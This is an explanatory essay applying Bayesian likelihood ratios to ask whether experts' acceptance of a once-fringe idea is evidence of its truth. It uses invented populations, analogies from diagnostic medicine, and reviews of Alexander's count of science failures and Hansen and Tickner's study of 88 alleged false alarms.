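# Whether mainstream acceptance is evidence that a once-fringe idea is true: reference classes and likelihood ratios

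## What does it mean to treat acceptance as evidence that an idea is true?

Experts sometimes dismiss an idea for years and then accept it. People who already believed the idea tend to see the change as vindication, and people with no view may take it as a reason to start believing. Both groups are using second-order evidence, because they rely on the experts' change of mind rather than the measurements and arguments behind it. In probability theory, how much this evidence is worth depends on how often true ideas gain acceptance, how often false ones do, and how common true ideas are among dismissed ones.

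### Fringe ideas, acceptance and verdicts

A fringe idea is a claim that most relevant experts dismiss or ignore at a stated date. The date matters because a theory can be fringe in one decade and mainstream in another. In *Fringe Theories*, Gradowski (2024) proposes a neutral sense of the word, in which most professional scientists do not take the theory seriously and the discipline's journals contain little discussion of it. Many writers instead use "fringe" to mean "obviously false", which would settle by definition whether fringe ideas are true. Gradowski also measures fringeness by the number of scientific norms a theory defies, such as having acceptable evidence or agreeing with established laws. That measure is less useful for estimating how often fringe ideas are true, because it partly selects for ideas with weak support.

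Acceptance is the later state in which most relevant experts or institutions treat the claim as true or as a serious possibility. Which ideas count as accepted depends on who counts as relevant. Homeopathy still has wide public acceptance and some official protection in the United States, according to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, although scientists rejected it long ago. It would therefore be included in a count of popular acceptance but not of scientific acceptance.

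A verdict is the later judgement, by a stated standard, that the claim was true or false. It has to rest on something besides acceptance, or every accepted idea would count as true and the experts would look infallible by definition. Continental drift went through all three stages. According to Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, geologists rejected it when they first debated it widely in the 1920s and established it as fact about forty years later. Instruments have since recorded the continents moving, and Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* cites this in answer to anyone who suspects that groupthink produced the consensus.

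### Bayes' rule in odds form

To put a figure on a new case one needs a reference class, the group of past cases from which the figures come. The class supplies three of them:

- the base rate, which is the share of ideas in the class that are true, counted before acceptance is known;
- the true-acceptance rate, *a*, which is the share of true fringe ideas that gain acceptance;
- the false-acceptance rate, *b*, which is the share of false fringe ideas that gain acceptance.

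The likelihood ratio is *a* divided by *b*.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a single multiplication:

**odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × (*a* / *b*)**

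If *p* is the base rate, an idea drawn at random from the class is both true and accepted with probability *p* × *a*, and both false and accepted with probability (1 − *p*) × *b*. An accepted idea must be one or the other, so the odds that it is true are the first probability divided by the second. This equals *p* / (1 − *p*), the odds before acceptance, multiplied by *a* / *b*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a diagnostic test's likelihood ratio as its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. Acceptance by experts works the same way, with the expert community as a test of unknown quality. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains, while a ratio above 1 raises them and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If a community accepted false ideas more readily than true ones, its ratio would be below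 1, and its acceptance of an idea would be a reason to doubt it.

The ratio is useful in practice because two people may agree on how much more likely experts are to accept a true idea than a false one, even if they disagree about how plausible a particular idea was at the start. If they do agree on the ratio, any remaining disagreement after the idea is accepted comes from their initial estimates of its plausibility.

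### One thousand invented ideas

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 fringe ideas, with all counts invented to make the arithmetic easy, 20 ideas are true. Over the following decades, 10 of the true ideas and 10 of the false ones gain acceptance.

| Assumed counts | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain acceptance | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Remain fringe | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

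The base rate is 20/1,000, or 2%, which makes the odds before acceptance 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The true-acceptance rate is 10/20, or 50%, and the false-acceptance rate is 10/980, or about 1%. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, which is exactly 49. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 1/49 × 49 = 1. The odds after acceptance are therefore even, so half of the accepted ideas are true, as the top row of the table shows.

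In the same counts, half of the true ideas and about 99% of the false ones remain fringe, so the likelihood ratio for remaining fringe is about 0.51 (calculated). This cuts the odds that an idea is true roughly in half, from 1:49 to 1:97. In this population, acceptance is strong evidence that an idea is true, but dismissal is weak evidence that it is false, because nearly all ideas are dismissed.

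It is hard to say how close real populations come to this. Gradowski writes that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, or at least have not yet reached the mainstream, but gives no count. She also warns against inferring much from the failures, since an idea is likely to fail, whatever its merits, if scientists refuse to look at it. Neglect of that sort lowers both *a* and *b*, but it changes their ratio only if it lowers one proportionally more than the other. If only 5 true and 5 false ideas gained acceptance, *a* / *b* would still be 49 (calculated).

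### Three quantities that people confuse

In the table, 10 of the 20 true ideas gain acceptance, and 10 of the 20 accepted ideas are true. Both shares are 50% only because the invented population has as many true ideas as accepted ones. If 30 false ideas gained acceptance instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the share of true ideas that gain acceptance would still be 50%, but the share of accepted ideas that are true would fall to 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 16 (all calculated). Someone deciding whether to believe an accepted idea needs the share of accepted ideas that are true, which even a long list of vindicated outcasts does not provide.

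Measured mortality figures separate the quantities more clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses United States data from 2000. In this comparison, dying that year stands for being true, and being 75 or over stands for being accepted. Of the people who died, 57% were 75 or over. Of the people who were 75 or over, 8.2% died. The likelihood ratio is 10.12, because people 75 or over were about ten times as common among the dead as among the survivors. A reader who mistook 57% for the risk of death at that age would overstate it by a factor of about seven.

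The slip is easy to make with fringe ideas. Gradowski reports that nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied came from people outside the discipline or outside institutions altogether. That is a share of the successes. It gives no hint of how many outsiders' theories succeed, which would require a count of the outsiders whose theories went nowhere. (Her cases are also ones with a known happy ending, and collecting cases with hindsight brings distortions of its own.)

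### The same ratio at different base rates

At a base rate of 2%, a likelihood ratio of 49 gives an accepted idea only an even chance of being true. The next table keeps *a* and *b* the same and changes only the number of true ideas among the 1,000.

| Base rate (assumed) | Odds before (calculated) | Odds after (calculated) | Share of accepted ideas that are true (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | about 1 to 10 | 8.9% |
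| 2% | 1 to 49 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | about 12 to 1 | 92.5% |

If 2 of the 1,000 ideas are true, one of them gains acceptance alongside about ten false ones, so an accepted idea is still probably wrong. If 200 are true, about 100 of them gain acceptance, along with eight false ones. The experts are equally discerning in every row, but the proportion of false ideas differs. Acceptance therefore makes an idea more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the idea before it was accepted.

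The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* works through a similar case with assumed figures. In a population where 3% use heroin, a drug test is positive for 95% of users and negative for 90% of non-users. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 (calculated), but a person who tests positive has only a 22.7% chance of being a user. The encyclopedia distinguishes incremental evidence, the amount by which a result raises a probability, from total evidence, the resulting probability. Mistaking incremental evidence for total evidence is the base rate fallacy. Similarly, acceptance could multiply an idea's odds of being true by 49 and still leave it with only a 50% chance, if it started at 2%.

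### What the choice of reference class fixes

The base rate, *a* and *b* are all estimated from the same reference class, so changing the class changes all three. We therefore can't calculate the likelihood ratio once and apply it to every new idea, adjusting only the base rate.

We can assume that 100 of the 1,000 invented ideas had published data behind them when the experts dismissed them, and that the other 900 had none. We can also assume that the ideas with data were more often true, and that the data made the false ones among them more persuasive.

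| | With data | Without data | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas (assumed) | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| True ideas (assumed) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True ideas that gain acceptance (assumed) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| False ideas that gain acceptance (assumed) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Base rate (calculated) | 15% | 0.56% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio (calculated) | 9.1 | 72 | 49 |
| Share of accepted ideas that are true (calculated) | 62% | 29% | 50% |

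Acceptance multiplies the odds by 72 for an idea without data and by only 9 for an idea with data, yet the accepted idea with data is about twice as likely to be true. Neither the ratio nor the base rate is informative alone, and taking them from different classes gives the wrong probability. For example, combining the 15% base rate for ideas with data with the ratio of 49 for the whole population gives a probability of about 90% (calculated), but the correct figure for ideas with data is 62%. When a new idea fits several classes, the choice between them can't be made by calculation.

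### Accepted as true, or accepted as worth studying

The definition of acceptance ranges from choosing to work on a theory to treating it as if it were true. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 called the first the context of pursuit and the second the context of acceptance. Laudan held that scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than their rivals. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, add that evidential standards are usually lower for pursuit than for acceptance, though pursuit can demand more in other respects, such as the promise of a powerful explanation.

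Suppose that in the invented population experts came to treat the 20 accepted ideas as true, and that a larger group, 15 true ideas and 135 false ones, had first come to seem worth studying. For that earlier event, *a* is 75%, *b* is about 14% and the likelihood ratio is 5.4, so an idea in this group has a 10% chance of being true (all calculated). Of these ideas, 10 of the 15 true ones and 10 of the 135 false ones are later accepted as true, which gives this second step a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying 5.4 by 9 gives the original 49. If experts have only begun to study an idea, the ratio is 5.4, and the further factor of 9 applies only once they accept the idea as true.

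Even a likelihood ratio of 5.4 may be too high for some decisions to pursue an idea. In Fischer and Duerr's economic view, scientists weigh what they could learn from a project, and how likely they are to learn it, against the resources it would take. Some projects would be informative whether or not the idea is true. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, Fischer notes, physicists broadly agreed that ruling the particle out would also advance the field. When experts would study an idea for what its refutation could teach them, they would be about as likely to study it if it were false, so the likelihood ratio of their interest is close to 1.

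Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, sets a strict bar for acceptance, requiring that at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community be willing to call a claim a scientific fact. He maintains that no claim that met this test has ever been overturned. If he is right, the false-acceptance rate at that bar is zero on the record so far, and the likelihood ratio is infinite. But one overlooked false idea would change that ratio greatly. Suppose 4 of the 20 true ideas in the invented population clear the bar and none of the 980 false ones do. If one false idea turned out to have cleared it too, the ratio would fall from infinity to 196, and the share of true ideas above the bar would fall from 100% to 80% (both calculated). The bar also excludes 16 of the 20 true ideas in this example, so failing to meet it is only weak evidence that an idea is false.

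## How does collecting cases with hindsight distort the ratio?

The invented population includes every fringe idea, remembered or not. Historians have no complete list, so they work mostly from ideas that people still talk about, which are often remembered because of how they turned out. Hindsight sampling means collecting cases because their outcome is already known and memorable. In the example below, it shrinks the likelihood ratio by a factor of about twenty, even though the historian judges every remembered idea correctly.

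### Four kinds of idea, unevenly remembered

An idea is either true or false, and either accepted or rejected (meaning still fringe). Each of these four cells has its own recording probability, which is the share of its ideas that end up in the historian's collection.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True | Over-recorded: prizes, textbooks and supporters keep the story of the early dismissal alive | Under-recorded: nobody yet knows that these ideas are true, so they pass for false |
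| False | Partly recorded: a few blunders are famous, but experts have quietly dropped others or not yet noticed them | Hardly recorded: most of these ideas leave no literature |

Lists of vindicated outsiders include only ideas that were both true and eventually accepted. Quartz, a business news site, published 20 cases of scientific ideas that experts first resisted and later accepted, from germ theory to quasicrystals. Quartz acknowledges in its introduction that rejected ideas usually turn out to be wrong, but the list contains none of those. Because it also omits true ideas that stayed rejected, a reader can't use it to calculate how often either true or false ideas gain acceptance. The list also counts continental drift twice, the second time as plate tectonics, and includes Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA, although that entry is about colleagues slighting her rather than rejecting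 an idea.

People drawn to a good story also count ideas that were never fringe. William Beaty, a science hobbyist, compiled a much-shared list of ridiculed scientists, and the blogger Scott Alexander checked its first ten entries in Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017). He gave full marks to two: Hannes Alfvén's work on plasma in space, which astronomers ignored for thirty years, and Bretz's theory that a colossal flood carved the scablands of Washington State. He gave half a point each to two more, so about three in ten fitted. Another scientist successfully tested Christian Doppler's effect in 1845, three years after Doppler proposed it, though he had supposedly faced two decades of bitter opposition. Alexander put the usual delay before recognition at perhaps ten years, which he thought reflected well on science. But he based that average on ideas that did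 win recognition, so it leaves out any that scientists still wrongly reject after a century, which would raise it.

How many vindicated ideas someone can name depends on who is remembering and what counts. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond blog, gives continental drift as about the only modern example its author can think of. *Is There a Pseudoscience Event Horizon?* (2013) gives none, but it requires a full pseudoscience whose core claims scientists later accepted. The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers doesn't qualify, because it met only the scepticism that scientists show towards most new ideas. The post's author is confident that no example exists, because if one did, pseudoscientists would be "forever flogging it". This in effect assumes a recording probability close to 100% for true, accepted ideas, which is reasonable where an idea has a vocal following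 but less safe elsewhere. Gradowski chose magnetoreception, the ability of birds to sense the Earth's magnetic field, as a test case partly because few people know its history.

Magnetoreception also shows why true, rejected ideas are hard to count. Naturalists proposed it in the nineteenth century, and the biologist August Weismann dismissed it in *Nature* as absurd. Several experiments then failed to find the effect. In 1966, Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel finally reported that robins changed direction when coils shifted the magnetic field around them. A historian writing in 1960 would have counted the idea as false and rejected, and any true idea that is still rejected today is miscounted in the same way. Historians can count some of these ideas in retrospect by checking whether each was still rejected a fixed time after it was proposed. Magnetoreception, for example, was true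 but still rejected fifty years after its proposal.

A false, accepted idea, in the sense used here, starts on the fringe and wins over the experts before it fails. Collections of such ideas often include orthodoxies that lasted too long instead. In the online magazine Edge (2010), the economist Richard Thaler asked for people's favourite examples of wrong scientific beliefs that were held for a long time, and suggested the flat earth and the geocentric world. Beaty wished the list of famous failures were longer, and offered polywater (a supposed new form of water) and N-rays (a supposed new form of radiation).

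False, rejected ideas are probably the largest group in reality too, but few historians write about theories that failed. The accounts that do exist come mostly from collectors. According to Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan gathered hundreds of "paradoxers" in the nineteenth century, people whose views differed from general opinion. Because he defined them by dissent rather than error, his definition does not by itself select for ideas that failed.

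### One historian's memory of the 1,000 ideas

Suppose a historian remembers every true idea that gained acceptance, but only some of the others.

| | Ideas in the population (assumed) | Ideas the historian recalls (assumed) | Recording probability (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, accepted | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| True, rejected | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| False, accepted | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| False, rejected | 970 | 10 | about 1% |

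The list of 27 ideas suggests that 83% of true ideas (10 of 12) are accepted, when the real rate is 50%. It also suggests that 33% of false ideas (5 of 15) are accepted, when the real rate is about 1%. The apparent likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, while the true value is 49. Of the 15 accepted ideas on the list, 10 (67%) are true, compared with a real share of 50%. All these figures are calculated.

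So the historian underrates acceptance as evidence but overestimates the share of accepted ideas that are true. The ratio falls mainly because the historian has forgotten 960 of the 970 false ideas that experts rejected. Without them, experts seem to accept one false idea in three, when they actually accept false ideas rarely. The share of accepted ideas that are true depends only on accepted ideas, and it rises because the historian remembers all of the true ones but only half of the false ones.

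The list distorts the base rate as well as the ratio. Of the 27 remembered ideas, 12 are true, or 44%. Multiplying the odds of 12 to 15 by the ratio of 2.5 gives 2 to 1, or 67% again. Because these figures agree, the historian cannot detect either error from the list alone. But applying the ratio of 2.5 to the correct base rate of 2% gives an accepted idea about a 5% chance of being true, compared with 67% using the list's own base rate (both calculated). The correct answer is 50%.

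For the general case, let *r* stand for a recording probability, with T or F for true or false and A or R for accepted or rejected. Then:

**apparent *a* = *a* × *r*(TA) / [*a* × *r*(TA) + (1 − *a*) × *r*(TR)]**

**apparent *b* = *b* × *r*(FA) / [*b* × *r*(FA) + (1 − *b*) × *r*(FR)]**

The apparent likelihood ratio is apparent *a* divided by apparent *b*, so it depends on all four recording probabilities. The odds that an accepted idea is true depend on only two:

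**apparent odds after acceptance = true odds after acceptance × *r*(TA) / *r*(FA)**

In the example this is 1 × 100% / 50%, or 2 to 1.

Whether people remember an idea depends on both whether it was true and whether experts accepted it. If the chance of recording an idea depended only on its truth, the recording probabilities would cancel in the formulas for *a* and *b*, and the ratio would be correct even on a list with far too many true ideas. If it depended only on acceptance, the ratio would be wrong, although the share of accepted ideas that are true would be correct.

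### The same problem in diagnostic medicine

Medical researchers face incomplete records whenever the definitive test for a disease is expensive or invasive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. They call the resulting error verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only positive results lead to the definitive test, a study overstates the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and understates its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. In the terms used here, *a* and *b* are both too high, as they were for the historian.

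In a 1983 paper in *Biometrics*, Begg and Greenes showed that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias the estimates, and that any correction needs assumptions about how cases were selected for verification. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* describes their method, which uses the proportions of ill and healthy people among those who had the definitive test to calculate the expected numbers among those who did not.

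The method also works for the 1,000 ideas if the historian has a complete register of them. Suppose the historian obtains verdicts on all 20 accepted ideas and on a random sample of 98 of the 980 rejected ones, and one of the 98 proves to be true. Counting only the ideas with verdicts gives an *a* of 10/11, a *b* of 10/107 and a ratio of about 9.7. Multiplying the sampled rejected ideas by ten gives 10 true and 970 false rejected ideas, which restores the ratio of 49.

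This correction works only if the historian picks the rejected ideas based on nothing but their rejection. Similarly, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, such as the share of people with a positive result who are ill, stay unbiased if doctors use only the test result to choose whose diagnosis to verify, but not if they also use other information. Scientists usually re-examine a rejected idea because it looks promising. If the 98 ideas were the most promising ones and included 5 of the 10 true ones, the correction would estimate that 50 rejected ideas were true and give a ratio of about 16 (calculated).

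Even a random sample of rejected ideas can give a misleading ratio, because so few of them are true. The PSA paper, a simulation study, concludes that the available corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, meaning ill people who test negative. Here, the equivalent of a false negative is a true idea that was rejected. A random sample of 98 of the 980 rejected ideas would contain none of the 10 true ones about 35% of the time, and the corrected ratio would then be 99. If the sample contained two, the ratio would be 32 (all calculated).

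Some medical studies compare people already known to be ill with separate controls, rather than drawing both from a single group of patients. A historian who compares famous vindications with famous follies does much the same. Researchers measured the effect of this design using 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests, collected from published meta-analyses. They compared studies of the same test with and without each design flaw, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds of one among the healthy. Studies with separate groups reported odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

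A later analysis of 487 studies estimated that the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had used this design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Its estimates were more certain for studies that gathered their data retrospectively (1.6 times as high) and for those that did not enrol patients consecutively (1.5 times). The size of these effects may differ even between diseases. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* covered 308 primary studies and found no statistically significant effects on the odds ratio after adjusting for differences between meta-analyses. Its estimate for flawed patient selection was 0.74, which would mean a lower odds ratio, but the interval ran from 0.36 to 1.51.

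In the invented population the diagnostic odds ratio is 97, and the historian's list reduces it to 10 (both calculated), so the error there also runs opposite to the usual medical one. Medical studies probably inflate the ratio because comparing the severely ill with the plainly healthy leaves out the patients who are hard to diagnose. A historian could inflate it in the same way by pairing plate tectonics with perpetual motion machines. Physicists were never close to accepting perpetual motion, so a list of similar false ideas would make *b* look tiny. The distortion therefore depends on which false ideas a historian remembers as well as how many.

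### Alexander's count of science failures

One response to hindsight sampling is to set the rules for inclusion before looking for cases. Alexander did this in Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?*. He wanted to know how far a non-expert should doubt the scientific consensus on climate change, and proposed to start from how often whole fields have gone badly wrong. A failure counts if it meets four criteria:

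- it happened after 1900;
- it concerned a fundamental paradigm of a field;
- scientists refused to listen to a large group, mostly outside the establishment, that was pressing a well-known and correct alternative for roughly the right reasons;
- everyone now agrees that the scientists were wrong.

Alexander could think of three failed paradigms: Freudian psychoanalysis, behaviourism in psychology, and Lysenkoism, the theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed in place of genetics. He supposed that there are about fifty fields of similar importance, each with room for five paradigms in a century, or 250 in all. Three failures in 250 is 1.2%. He then added three more that he strongly suspected but would not name, which made 2.4%, and allowed for having spotted only half of the failures not yet recognised, which made 3.6%. None of these figures is measured, because the percentages are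 calculated from an assumed total and Alexander's own judgements about which paradigms failed.

The rules do make the count easier to check, since a critic can propose a fourth case and argue about whether it qualifies. They also leave a good deal out. An error that nobody challenged at the time fails the third criterion, and an error still in dispute fails the fourth. (Verdicts differ even on the cases Alexander admitted: Quartz lists Freud's idea of the unconscious among the vindicated.)

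Rules about which cases qualify cannot recover cases that nobody remembers. Oligopsony, the first commenter on the post, observed that two of the three failures come from a field Alexander knows especially well and that the third is very widely publicised. On Alexander's assumptions, psychiatry and psychology have ten paradigms between them and two failures, a rate of 20%. The other 48 fields have 240 paradigms and one failure, a rate of 0.4% (both calculated). Alexander's explanation is that psychology is a fuzzier science, with more errors. Oligopsony's remark suggests that Alexander was more likely to think of psychology's errors, and the count is consistent with both explanations. If the other fields had failed at a quarter of psychology's rate, they would have 12 failures, and the overall rate would be 5.6% instead of 1.2% (both calculated).

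This method estimates the share of accepted paradigms that are false, whether or not they started as fringe ideas. Because it includes no rejected ideas, it would not produce *a*, *b* or a likelihood ratio even with perfect recall.

### What a sound cohort needs

A cohort is a set of cases fixed before their verdicts were known. To build one, a historian needs a source that listed fringe ideas at a stated date without regard to whether they would prove true, such as a journal's record of every paper it rejected in a given year. A debunker's book from the period is a poorer source because its author probably chose the claims that looked most absurd. For warnings of harm, Edward Lawless's cohort of public alarms about technology comes closer to the ideal than a list of warnings that proved correct.

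The historian should then follow every idea for the same length of time and judge accepted and rejected ideas by the same standard. In the analysis of 184 medical studies, measured diagnostic odds ratios were 2.2 times as high when researchers used one reference test for positive results and another for negative ones, and 1.3 times as high when the people interpreting the reference test knew the result of the test under study. The historian would make the equivalent mistakes by looking up accepted ideas in textbooks and rejected ones in sceptics' encyclopaedias, or by telling the judges which ideas the experts had accepted. Judges can hardly avoid knowing what happened to continental drift, but the historian can at least write down beforehand which observations would settle each claim.

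A cohort must also be large. At a base rate of 2% and a true-acceptance rate of 50%, a cohort of 100 ideas would contain about two true ones, one of them accepted. Even the full 1,000 ideas include only ten that are true and accepted, ten that are true and rejected, and ten that are false and accepted. Begg and Greenes's method saves labour because the historian can judge every accepted idea but only a random sample of the rejected ones. The sample must still be big enough to include some of the true ideas that experts reject. In the invented population, a sample of 300 rejected ideas would miss all ten true ones about 3% of the time, and a sample of 98 would miss them all about 35% of the time (both calculated).

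## What happens when the verdict on an idea is disputed?

So far the historian has always known which of the 1,000 ideas were true. Real historians have to look it up, usually in textbooks, official reviews or the statements of scientific academies, and most of the people who write these belong to the community that accepted or rejected the idea. If that community was wrong about an idea, these sources will probably repeat the mistake. The verdict therefore partly reflects whether the idea was accepted, and comparing the two makes the experts look more discerning than they are.

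### Errors that follow acceptance

Suppose that judges from the mainstream label 3 of the 10 false accepted ideas as true and 3 of the 10 true rejected ideas as false, and get everything else right. They still count 20 true ideas and 980 false ones, so the base rate looks correct. But 13 of the 20 ideas they label true have gained acceptance, against 7 of the 980 they label false, so six wrong verdicts in 1,000 raise the apparent likelihood ratio from 49 to 91.

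Mistakes unrelated to acceptance lower the ratio instead. If the judges get one idea in ten wrong, whether or not experts accepted it, they label as true 97 of the 970 false ideas that experts rejected. These far outnumber the ideas that really are true, so only 10 of the 116 ideas labelled true have gained acceptance, and the ratio drops to 7.6.

| Verdicts (assumed) | Apparent *a* (calculated) | Apparent *b* (calculated) | Apparent ratio (calculated) | Accepted ideas labelled true (calculated) |
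|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50% | 1.02% | 49 | 50% |
| Six errors that follow acceptance | 65% | 0.71% | 91 | 65% |
| One in ten wrong, regardless of acceptance | 8.6% | 1.13% | 7.6 | 50% |
| Acceptance alone settles the verdict | 100% | 0% | infinite | 100% |

If judges counted every accepted idea as true, no accepted idea would be judged false, so the likelihood ratio would be infinite for any community, even one that accepted ideas by drawing lots. Such a ratio can't show whether acceptance is evidence of truth.

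A verdict is safest when it rests on observations that would have been the same whatever experts believed, such as the instrument readings for continental drift. Few ideas get such a test, and moral claims may not allow one. For warnings of harm, historians mostly rely on official reviews, which can themselves be biased. Zwanenberg et al. (2025) argue that asymmetric scrutiny of evidence is fairly widespread across regulatory jurisdictions, and that it hides opportunities to reduce harm. If they are right, a historian who trusts those reviews will count some true warnings as false alarms.

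### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle is the policy of acting against a possible harm before the science is certain. Its critics say it leads governments to regulate harmless things, and have published many examples. Hansen and Tickner checked those examples one by one in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report.

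They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares", "over-regulation" and "false alarms", followed up cross-references and websites, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books, including one by Allan Mazur, who reached his own verdicts on warnings from 1948 to 1971.

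A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if it met both parts of a definition:

- regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label;
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the risk they had suspected.

"High confidence" comes from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it means 67% to 95%. The measure of acceptance here is regulatory action, which did not include commissioning more research or putting a substance on a list of chemicals of concern.

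Hansen and Tickner took their verdicts first from reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization and the IPCC. If these had no recent review, they used national ones, such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or Britain's Royal Society. If there were none of those either, they reviewed the journals themselves. They tended to accept a case as a false positive when the reviews agreed and to dismiss it when the reviews conflicted, unless they could explain the conflict in a way that most scientists in the field found valid.

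This is a sensible way to find informed opinion, but most verdicts come from the kinds of bodies that also regulate or advise regulators. The FDA's reviews, for example, could help settle a case, even though its own reluctance to approve food irradiation was one of the cases.

Hansen and Tickner print a label for each of the 88 cases. Counting the labels gives these totals:

| Category | Criterion | Cases (calculated) |
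|---|---|---|
| Real risks | There is a hazard, and people or the environment are exposed to it | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or exposure is uncertain, or the evidence is in dispute | 32 |
| Unregulated alarms | Someone raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | The activity poses some other risk that the critics overlooked | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-offs | Acting against one risk creates another | 6 |
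| Regulatory false positives | Regulators acted, and the suspected risk was not real | 4 |

Two of the four false positives were failed forecasts. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some of them developed a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The other two false positives were about food. One was the warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The other was the FDA's long reluctance to approve food irradiation.

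Hansen and Tickner call four of the 88 cases false, or 4.5%. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too makes 15, or 17%, and adding the 32 undecided cases makes 47, or 53% (all percentages calculated). The false share therefore depends mostly on how one classifies these two groups.

Of the remaining 84 cases, only 60 were real risks or still undecided. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union Law* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes all 84 that way, which is an easy mistake to make. Hansen and Tickner set aside the other 24 because nobody had regulated the activity, because it posed a different risk, or because the remedy had risks too. Some cases fit more than one category. Nuclear power is listed under "too narrow a definition of risk", but according to a footnote it would also qualify as an unregulated alarm, since the American moratorium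 on new plants was never official.

### A false alarm that no regulator acted on

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. A series of large studies then found no link, and several reviews concluded that the studies supporting one were seriously flawed. Ten of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding in 2004, by which time vaccination rates in the United Kingdom had fallen.

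The evidence that Hansen and Tickner cite shows that the MMR scare was a false alarm, but they class it as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That is reasonable for their purpose of finding out how often precaution misleads regulators. It is also right for a count of false ideas that gained acceptance, if acceptance means regulatory action. But the heading "mistaken false positives" is a problem because it groups MMR with acid rain and asbestos in schools, when the critics who called the MMR scare baseless were right about the vaccine, even if they were wrong to blame regulators.

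The label also depends on whether a government acts, not only on the evidence about the vaccine. If one government had suspended MMR for a month in 1999, the same studies would have made the case a regulatory false positive. Governments do not all act at the same point. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 pieces of European Union legislation and court decisions, and found that the level of uncertainty or severity needed to justify precaution was poorly defined. Legislators followed the European Commission's guidance inconsistently, and judges followed it more often. Two warnings with equally good evidence could therefore receive different labels.

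An estimate of the false-acceptance rate, *b*, needs cases like MMR in the denominator. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the list would contain 15 false warnings, of which regulators acted on four, or 27% (calculated). This is a poor estimate of *b* for warnings in general, because critics of regulation seldom write about false alarms that nobody heeded, and because some of the 11 may have been true, since all they have in common is that no regulator acted.

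### Cox, the Scientific Alliance and the replies

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first reported these four false positives, from the same 88 cases, in the *Risk Analysis* article *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Later that year, the journal published a critique by Cox (2007), *Regulatory False Positives*. Cox thought the project was an excellent idea but objected that its criteria labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm.

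Cox says the authors treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Cox also says they took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Criteria like these can lead to a nonexistent risk being counted as real, which could be another reason the authors found so few false alarms.

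The criteria are also lopsided. A case counts as a false positive only if there is high confidence that the risk does not exist, but the criterion for a real risk, "hazard and exposure", has no stated level of confidence. Hansen and Tickner defend the strict standard for false positives by comparing it with the practice of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Their standard is less strict than the agency's, but a rule that makes harmlessness hard to establish will still yield few false positives, however many there really are.

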